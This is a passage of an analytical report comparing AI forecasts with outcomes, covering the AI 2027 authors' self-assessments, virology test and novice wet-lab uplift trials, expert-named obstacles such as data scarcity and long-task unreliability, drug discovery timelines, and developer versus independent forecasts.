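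Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. That is close to the 12 in the polls, but nobody has measured the shares used in this calculation, and different shares would have given a different result.

### The AI 2027 authors grade themselves

Several *AI 2027* authors and their colleagues have tested their forecasts in public. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 in the 2025 survey, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came eighth among the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced o3. The team's largest errors were on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where they expected faster progress than occurred. The results are good, but they cover only staff who agreed to be named, and Eli Lifland, who decided how the questions resolved,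 stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

Over the following year they made the opposite error. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. Even his version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's assessment that AI had reached that speed-up by then, about five months ahead of the original scenario. If that is right, a 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.92. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

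Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a probability, which made their apparent error easy to see. But whether the forecast was wrong depends on an uncertain measurement at a single company. If the true acceleration was 1.4 times, the figure METR found across all developers, then the event they gave a 4% chance did not happen and their forecast was good.

*AI 2027* does much worse in Naam's comparison, where its task lengths at an 80% success rate are more than 110 times those in the data from OpenAI and Google. The scenario can be too cautious about the pace of progress on benchmarks and far too optimistic about the length of real tasks AI can complete, because the two measures cover different kinds of work.

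The November update now gives a unanimous forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, let alone announce its decision, so checking the forecast will require either a stricter definition or another evaluator with access to a company's internal data.

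## Virology and laboratory work: forecasts too low, then too high

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2025 were fairly accurate, but every group that forecast how much AI would help METR's programmers was far too optimistic. Similarly, in two biology studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match expert virologists on a written test, and then expected it to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did.

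### Matching virologists on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both laboratory biology and biosecurity. Most respondents expected AI to reach this level only after 2030.

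The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME story that Wish Pittsburgh republished. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then made the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached the level by April 2025. The median forecast was more than five years too late. Luca Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026) that o3 outperformed 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties.

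The respondents' error was partly excusable, because AI's results on the test were not yet known, so they had no trend to extend. Superforecasters had also been too cautious about Olympiad gold and other AI benchmarks. The biologists knew virology, but the answer depended mainly on how fast language models were improving.

The survey covered 13 possible capabilities, and most experts expected AI to reach them between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks AI has probably reached a second one early, the ability to do well on long written questions about biological threats. Both of these capabilities involve answering questions, while other scenarios involved physical work, such as AI enabling half of non-experts to make a live virus.

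### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The institute's other study was about a trial of hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant work. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no technical instructions.

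The study had five tasks, and its main measure was how many people completed all three "core" tasks, which represent the central steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The biological materials were low-risk. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models' safety filters were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the low success rates.

While the trial was in progress, Active Site asked the institute to collect forecasts of the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts of 77 people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result and the trial designers' planning assumptions.

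| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Forecasting 12% for both groups, on the assumption that AI would make no difference, would have cut the error for the AI group from 22 percentage points to 7. The same kind of assumption would have failed on the written test, where AI overtook the virologists within months.

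With so few successes, one or two people could have changed the result. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate is about 1% to 13% for the AI group and about 2% to 15% for the internet group. The median forecast of 12% for the internet group may therefore have been right. The forecast of 27% for the AI group was clearly too high, and the superforecasters' 16% probably was too.

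The trial is less informative about how much AI helped. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that range. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, because Hong and colleagues had based its sample size on much higher success rates.

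Results for the separate tasks suggest a modest benefit, with the AI group doing better on four of the five. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. However, the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit, and they did not plan this analysis before the trial.

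Forecasters may also have underestimated how much harder it is to finish three tasks than one. If the tasks were independent, a 27% chance of finishing all three would require a success rate of about 65% on each. The AI group exceeded this for growing cells, but its success rates on the other two core tasks were only 16% and 18%, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The trial's designers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but beginners did much better at it than expected and much worse than expected at the other two tasks.

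### Were the virologists worse forecasters?

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. The groups were small, so the differences between them are noisy. Parry and colleagues calculated p-values, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

| Comparison | Forecast for internet only | Forecast for internet and AI |
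|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | p = 0.18 | p = 0.07 |
| Superforecasters against all experts | p = 0.73 | p = 0.24 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant. The significance tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can shift, while the published forecasts are medians. Parry and colleagues therefore also drew repeated random samples from their respondents and recalculated the medians. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which is too strong if it failed in nearly a quarter of the samples.

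They also ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions whose answers were known. The top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Chance alone would have put about six superforecasters and three virologists there. But all the questions came from one project, and a group that habitually expects little to happen would have done well on them whether or not it understood laboratory work.

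The ranking also changes if we compare forecasts of how much AI would help. The virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, and the superforecasters' medians imply twice as likely. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate for the three core tasks is 1.3 times, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. A ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was expecting 30% of people with almost no training to succeed without AI.

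The evidence gives no reason to prefer field experts' forecasts of such a trial, but it is too weak to show that superforecasters are better in general.

### A test score and a pair of hands

In the written-test survey, forecasters predicted how fast AI would improve. The trial was already under way with existing models, so its forecasters had to judge how much those models would help beginners in eight weeks. By then o3's score on the virology test was public, and a model that outperforms virologists on a written test seems likely to help a lot in a laboratory.

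Novices benefit a great deal from AI on written and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for those with only the internet. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory trial also tested novices with AI, so inexperience alone does not explain why AI helped so much less there.

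Experts write clear questions for benchmarks, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that existing benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers and may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

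Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The forecasters were in much the same position as the participants without AI.

Their mistake may also reflect a general tendency that has little to do with biology. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies, and the forecasts for METR's trial fit that pattern.

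Neither study shows whether AI can surpass experts at laboratory work. The trial compared beginners with other beginners, so even if AI helped a lot, those using it could still have performed far worse than a trained virologist.

### Newer models and more skilled users

One could object that the trial tested old models on people who did not know how to use them. AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended.

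There is good evidence for the part about old models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with AI. One core task included choosing materials, which participants could do at a computer. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Their notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. The others often failed to do so because the AI had given them bad advice. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

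The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit. But correct advice on this task would not have raised the share of the AI group completing all three tasks to the median forecast of 27%. Only 18% completed the virus task, so at most 18% could have completed all three.

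Newer models also have trouble with decisions that depend on judgment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

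More practice with AI could have helped the participants, who had four hours of training in using it. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to examine. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, professional scientists also get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere in their work.

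In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported results more favourable to AI. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and the institute's internal studies found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These results are compatible with the trial, because writing a workable plan is closer to the written tests, and four of Active Site's 77 AI users also succeeded at hard tasks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for AI to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

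### What the forecasters changed

Three months after their first answers, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. They had also estimated the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate forecasters.

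A small change seems reasonable, since a trial of beginners is little evidence of what trained people could do with AI. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues treat as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, and people who copy each other can agree without becoming more accurate.

Forecasters may be poor judges of how future evidence would change their minds. In the written-test survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and said it would be 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists. AI had done so by April 2025, yet the median forecaster in the later study still gave a baseline risk of 0.3%. The later study surveyed a different group and defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, but a fivefold increase should still have been visible. This is a reason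 to be cautious about another conditional forecast, that the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a new trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. After seeing the 2025 result, most lowered their forecasts for the AI group. The new medians were 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Half the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. These forecasts may be too close to the 2025 result, because newer models have stopped making some of the earlier mistakes.

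Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as future work. A new trial of the same size could not settle which forecast is right, because in a group of 77 the difference between 7% and 11% is about three people. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 5% from one of 10%. The 2025 trial had 153 people in total and cost $1.9 million.

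## The technical obstacles forecasters name

Forecasters who expect slow progress in a field usually name something that will hold AI back, such as a shortage of data or an inability to invent new ideas. These claims can be checked against results, just as predicted dates can. If an obstacle is as serious as forecasters say, AI should improve more slowly in fields where it exists.

### What the LEAP panel expects

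In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP experts an open question about the main cognitive limitations of AI systems, then and by 2030. Murphy and colleagues define a cognitive limitation as any deficiency that constrains AI's economic value or impact on the world. The institute offered $200 prizes for the best answers, partly to encourage experts to name limitations that few others would mention. It then sorted the answers into seven groups.

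In August and September 2025, the experts forecast what share of the panel would still call each limitation serious in January 2031. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the median forecast and the range of the middle half of forecasts.

| Limitation | What it means | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | AI can't reliably notice its own mistakes, ask for help when it should, or keep learning after training | 55% | 30–70% |
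| Embodiment | AI copes badly with the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalisation | AI does badly at tasks unlike those in its training | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | AI gives plausible but false answers | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | AI reasons poorly outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration | AI systems can't divide up work and coordinate with one another | 30% | 10–40% |
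| Long-term memory | AI doesn't retain information between sessions | 20% | 10–40% |

Each percentage is a forecast of how the panel will split, not a probability, so an expert who was certain of an even split on embodiment would answer 50%. The panel's standards may also rise. AI in 2031 might hallucinate a tenth as often as in 2025, but if hospitals still couldn't rely on it, panellists could fairly call hallucination serious. Because the forecasts are about future opinion, they are harder to learn from than forecasts of a measurement.

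The public's median estimates for the seven limitations were all between 25% and 35%, so the public as a group barely distinguished between them. The experts did distinguish between them, but disagreed with one another. Some thought more computing power and data would be enough to overcome most of the limitations. Others thought the limitations were linked and that AI needed an entirely new design.

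In its open question, the institute gave "short task horizons" as an example of a limitation. The final list of seven does not include them, even though METR measures them directly. The list also leaves out obstacles outside the AI, such as slow experiments and the effort of checking answers.

Collaboration already looks like less of a problem. In September 2026, up to 10,000 copies of OpenAI's model worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem. But those copies all had one owner, and some panellists worried about AI systems that belong to companies with competing interests.

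### Answers that are expensive to check

Developers can train a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task, but a person or a program has to grade each attempt. Suppose a model needs a million graded attempts to learn a skill. If a program grades each one for a tenth of a cent, the grading costs $1,000. If a specialist who earns $150 an hour spends ten minutes on each, it costs $25 million. The model also learns only what the specialist can recognise as good work.

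AI should therefore advance fastest where computers can grade the work. Results in mathematics and coding fit this pattern, as does METR's finding that AI models were poor at designing useful evaluations. In 2025, one LEAP respondent predicted superhuman performance in "formal closed-system domains like math, code" but not in reasoning about "the messy open world".

Diagnosis fits this pattern less well. Checking a diagnosis can take months of follow-up, but general models outperform individual generalist physicians on difficult written cases. The models presumably learned much of their medicine by reading, which doesn't require anyone to grade their answers. The difficulty of checking answers may therefore do little to stop AI from reaching the level of experts who have written down what they know. It should matter more above that level, because no text explains how to do better than the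 experts.

The claim that AI could not do original mathematics has proved wrong. In the summer of 2025, an expert on the panel wrote that the current generation seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". The expert thought it could get new results with known techniques, but that top mathematicians would find these very easy. About a year later AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November 2026 it proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI used a general model with a proof checker, much as the panel's optimists had suggested.

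The expert may have been right about the AI of 2025, but was wrong to use a description of existing systems as a forecast for later ones. The creativity behind the Riemann proof was arguably partly human, but people seem to have contributed less to the Navier–Stokes proof.

### Rare cases

An AI system usually learns to handle common situations first because it sees them most often. Suppose a job involves a million kinds of situation, where the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. A system that has learned the 1,000 most common kinds can handle 52% of the situations it meets. That rises to 68% with 10,000 kinds and 84% with 100,000. Each gain of 16 percentage points requires learning ten times as many kinds. Real jobs won't follow this pattern exactly, but it shows how progress can seem fast at first and then take years to finish.

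Driving fits this pattern. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver, but nobody sells a car that can drive anywhere without supervision. Some LEAP panellists argued that a Waymo car is basically a robot on wheels, so navigating the real world must be manageable. That is true for a taxi service with remote staff to help when a car gets stuck, but much less so for a robot that has to work alone on a farm or a building site.

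Rare cases hardly slowed mathematics, where one success is enough. The obstacle is serious when AI must deal with whatever comes along.

### Unreliability over long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. To have a 90% chance of doing all 100 without an error, it has to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

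If errors occur at a constant rate, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H), where H is the time horizon at a 50% success rate. A system with a horizon of 27 hours, the longest METR has reported for public models, would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. A hospital can't use a system that succeeds half the time, though a programmer can, because tests will show when it has failed.

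Many of the expert respondents called metacognition the main unsolved limitation, and one wrote that "serious fundamental advances are needed". They had good reason to take it seriously, because a system that catches and corrects nine out of ten of its own mistakes can work about ten times as long at the same reliability.

Even so, time horizons have probably grown faster than the panel expected. Longer horizons don't prove that AI has become better at noticing its mistakes, since it may simply make fewer. Radiologists' lead over AI on difficult scans, for example, was larger when the scoring penalized confident mistakes.

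Experts were least worried about memory. Most thought engineers could solve it and disagreed mainly about how long that would take. But one pointed out that human experts work continuously for years, far longer than a 27-hour horizon.

### Scarce data and practical skills

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had written for other purposes, but no comparable record exists of how a plumber's hands move. A roboticist on the LEAP panel called physical AI "severely data restricted". To collect the data, developers have to put robots to work in real places, but few people want a robot that hasn't learned the job yet.

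Data can also be biased, because people record some kinds of cases far more often than others. An AI system then does worst on cases unlike those in its training data. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes a test by Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-design company founded by Demis Hassabis, of AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that can predict how a potential drug will fit onto a protein. On the structures least like its training data, the model placed the drug molecule accurately about a quarter of the time.

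By February 2026, Isomorphic's newer system succeeded on about half of the unfamiliar structures in a test the company ran itself, double the success rate of about two years earlier. The improvement was smaller on familiar structures. Even with about half of the unfamiliar cases still failing, that is fast progress on what is supposed to be a stubborn weakness.

Sometimes a new method can use existing data. For example, Alibaba trained RADAR on radiologists' old reports instead of labelling scans for one disease at a time.

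Practical skills are another obstacle because people often can't put what they know into words. Active Site's laboratory trial gives mixed evidence for this. AI did not help more beginners complete all three core tasks, but they did better than expected at growing cells, which is usually learned from a mentor. People also learn to drive by doing it, and Waymo's cars now drive well after millions of miles. Physical skills may therefore be hard for AI mainly where it can't get enough practice, which is another shortage of data.

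### Experiments that take years: drug discovery

Drug development is an example of a field where experiments are slow. Researchers identify a target in the body, often a protein, design a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in the laboratory and on animals. They then test it in people, in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage, Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in as many as 3,000 patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve it.

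Murphy and colleagues gave the LEAP panel average durations for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020. Phase 1 took 2.3 years, Phase 2 took 3.6, Phase 3 took 3.3 and approval took 1.3, a total of 10.5 years. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate of up to 15 years for the whole process. Even if an AI instantly completed all the work before Phase 1, a 15-year project would still take 10.5 years.

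AI can also help by designing drugs that fail less often. The panel received figures from a 2024 study by Boston Consulting Group, in which 80% to 90% of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, compared with historical averages of about 40% to 65%. In Phase 2, about 40% succeeded, no better than usual. If AI-discovered molecules also do as well as other drugs in Phase 3, where 58% succeed, about 20% of those that enter trials will pass all three phases, compared with 9% to 15% of other drugs.

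This advantage is uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites an FDA figure that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1. If 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 96%, so their true success rate may be no higher than the FDA's figure. The pattern is still plausible, because software can predict many properties that make a molecule safe, but a safe molecule that hits its target may still do nothing for the disease. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug failed to get beyond an early trial.

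#### What the panel forecast

LEAP asked what share of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. The median expert predicted 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers for 2027 and 2030 but predicted 45% for 2040, while the public predicted 15%. The superforecasters were unusually optimistic here, since they expect slightly less progress than experts do on most AI questions. The median superforecaster gave a one-in-four chance that the share in 2040 would exceed 80%.

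The optimists expected AI to speed up drug design and perhaps to simulate part of what trials now test. They thought nearly every company would use AI as a standard tool by 2040. Some expected looser regulation. The pessimists thought the industry was slow to change and political disruption at the FDA would delay approvals. They also pointed out that early AI drugs had done well in Phase 1 but no better than other drugs in Phase 2.

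Both sides had a reasonable argument about sales. A few drugs earn most of the money, which is why a new drug's average revenue in its third year is $600 million while the median is $260 million. One AI-discovered blockbuster could greatly raise AI's share of sales, but many approvals might barely change it if they are mainly for rare diseases.

The trial durations make the forecasts easier to judge. The question counts only drugs approved in the named year or the year before, and AI methods from after 2022 must have played an essential part in developing them. A drug that entered Phase 1 at the start of 2024 would, on average, win approval in mid-2034, so the 5% forecast for 2030 can come true only if some drugs move much faster than average. Most drugs approved in 2039 and 2040 will enter Phase 1 between about 2028 and 2030. The 45% forecast for 2040 is therefore less extreme than it sounds,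 because it depends largely on how many companies will be designing drugs with AI within the next few years.

#### What has happened so far

The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug by July 2026, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), and AIAIAI.FYI still listed none as of its 18 November check. The closest candidate, the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, is due for a decision in early 2027. The company Nimbus discovered it using both physics-based simulations and machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered.

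Zasocitinib probably shouldn't count for the LEAP forecast because, given how long trials take, Nimbus almost certainly designed it before 2023. If the judges exclude it, the share for 2027 will probably be zero. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so the question covers about 100, and one drug with average sales would account for about 1% of the total. The experts' 1.6% was equivalent to one or two average drugs, so they would have missed by a small amount, though a forecast of no change would have been exactly right.

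Developers have made much larger claims. Hassabis said in 2025 that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", and suggested this might take about a decade. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thought such AI might arrive as early as 2026, so the 5 to 10 years would end in the 2030s at the earliest.

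Amodei anticipated the objection about slow trials, arguing that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. This is partly right, because a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients for a trial to detect it. But researchers testing a drug that prevents heart attacks still have to wait for heart attacks to occur in the control group.

Isomorphic's own dates can be checked sooner. Hassabis said in 2025 that the company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. On 20 January 2026 he said the first trials would come by the end of 2026, and Reuters reported this as a delay (*Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). In May he said he "misspoke" about 2025 and had meant preclinical trials, which come before tests on people and which the company had begun (Quartz, 2026).

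On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive preclinical results. Hassabis said the money would help drive its first drugs "towards clinical trials". MoveTheNeedle.news noted that the company had not said which drug it would test first or when the first person would take it, which was discouraging with six weeks left before the revised deadline.

If we accept Hassabis's correction, he met his 2025 date. But "clinical trials" has a clear meaning in the drug industry, and the correction came more than four months after the deadline.

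Isomorphic had not started any trials, so this delay happened during the design and preclinical work that its AI is meant to speed up. The slower stage, clinical trials, is still to come, and a drug that enters Phase 1 at the end of 2026 and takes the average time will reach patients in mid-2037, if it works. At a 20% success rate, a company needs four drugs in trials to have a better than even chance of getting one approved. Isomorphic also plans to license its drugs to other companies after early trials, according to Fortune (2025), so it will not control the later dates.

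Hassabis's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, in a field where a computer can check the answer, was off by about two months. His forecast in a field that needs laboratory work was off by at least a year, though he had much the same inside knowledge of AI for both.

### How far progress differs between fields

METR compared several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), using existing benchmarks and estimates of how long the tasks take people. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best systems had 50% horizons of about one to three hours or more, which doubled every two to six months. For tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

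A gap of 40 to 100 times is only five to seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind software. Later results fit this fairly well, since by the end of 2025 AI had roughly matched computer science students on OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used. Forecasters who saw how bad AI was at clicking buttons in 2024 could easily have mistaken this delay for a lasting obstacle.

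Driving is different because the rate itself is lower. At 0.6 doublings a year, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years, compared with 13 months at one doubling every four months. The comparison is rough, because a driving horizon measures how long a car can go before a person has to step in, which isn't quite the length of a task, but it is consistent with the slow arrival of self-driving cars.

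A forecaster who thinks a field is hard for AI should look at how fast AI is improving in it as well as how good it is now. Time horizons won't help with drug trials, where most of the time is spent waiting to see what happens to patients.

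## Developers and independent forecasters compared

Technical obstacles slow progress no matter who is forecasting it, so they can't explain why developers and independent forecasters disagree. The table compares the two groups' main forecasts in the six fields and lists virology's written test and laboratory trial separately.

| Field | Developer's forecast | Independent forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
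|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Suleyman, 2025: "line of sight" to medical superintelligence in two to three years | No close match | Open until November 2028 | Not yet known |
| Radiology | Hinton, 2016: better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | No close match | Better on some kinds of scan, not on all | Too early |
| Self-driving cars | Executives, from 2017: 18 forecasts with deadlines up to 2025 | Brooks, 2018: taxis that stop anywhere, not before 2032 | All 18 failed; Waymo had nearly such a service by January 2025 | Executives too early, Brooks too late |
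| Mathematics | Hassabis, January 2025: a Millennium problem solved by July 2026 | LEAP, September 2025: 20% by 2030 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 | Hassabis slightly too early, LEAP too late |
| Software | Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | No close match | Roughly right at Anthropic, wrong for the world | Too early |
| Virology, written test | No close match | Biologists and superforecasters, early 2025: AI matches the best virologists after 2030 | Reached by April 2025 | Too late |
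| Virology, laboratory | No close match | 77 forecasters, 2025: 27% of beginners with AI finish three tasks | 5.2% finished | Too high |

A developer and an independent forecaster gave dates for roughly the same thing only in driving and mathematics. In driving, neither side clearly did better. By January 2026, the executives' oldest deadlines were seven years past, and nothing they had promised had happened. Brooks was right about more limited taxi services, but his date for taxis that stop anywhere was at least seven years too late. In mathematics, Hassabis came much closer than the LEAP panel, even though the panel answered at least seven months after he spoke and already knew that AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. That difference is striking, but one clear result is no basis for preferring either group.

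The developers' errors in the table are all predictions that were too early, partly because of how developers phrase their forecasts. A forecast that something will happen by 2020 comes true if it happens in 2018, so it can fail only by being too early. Brooks's "not before" dates have the opposite bias. Developers sometimes underestimate AI or themselves. Waymo promised ten cities for 2026 and served 14 by September, and OpenAI's researchers did not expect to solve any of the Millennium problems.

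The errors also depend on the kind of question. Independent forecasters underestimated AI on tests it takes alone, such as the virology questions and the Olympiad, and overestimated how much it would help people at work, in both the laboratory trial and METR's first trial of programmers. Developers' forecasts were most accurate when AI could do the whole task inside a company, and less accurate when the outcome depended on roads, hospitals or other companies' programmers. Seven rows are too few to show that these patterns hold generally.

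### The LEAP panel and the heads of AI companies

LEAP allows a broader comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years, asking five or six questions about once a month. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

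Murphy and colleagues looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, but most of those they listed did not take part. Of 1,640 people from industry, 57 (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with 11% of those from policy organisations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Weighting the answers to correct for such differences barely changed the results, though it cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

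According to Murphy and colleagues, the heads of leading AI companies expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis's forecast falls outside that range, because in August 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, or 2030 at the earliest. Elon Musk thought it "increasingly likely" in December 2024 that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In late 2025, the best general model correctly diagnosed 51% of a set of difficult scans, while radiologists correctly diagnosed 83%, so we can safely count his forecast as wrong.

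The panel was much more cautious. It considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and gave a 28% chance to a slow one in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform the world.

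But the experts had forecast a vote, not those probabilities. As with LEAP's question about cognitive limitations, they predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. Two experts can give the same answer to that question even if they disagree about how likely a scenario is. For example, Anna sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her best forecast of the vote is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%. Ben sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. His best forecast is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, which is also 23%.

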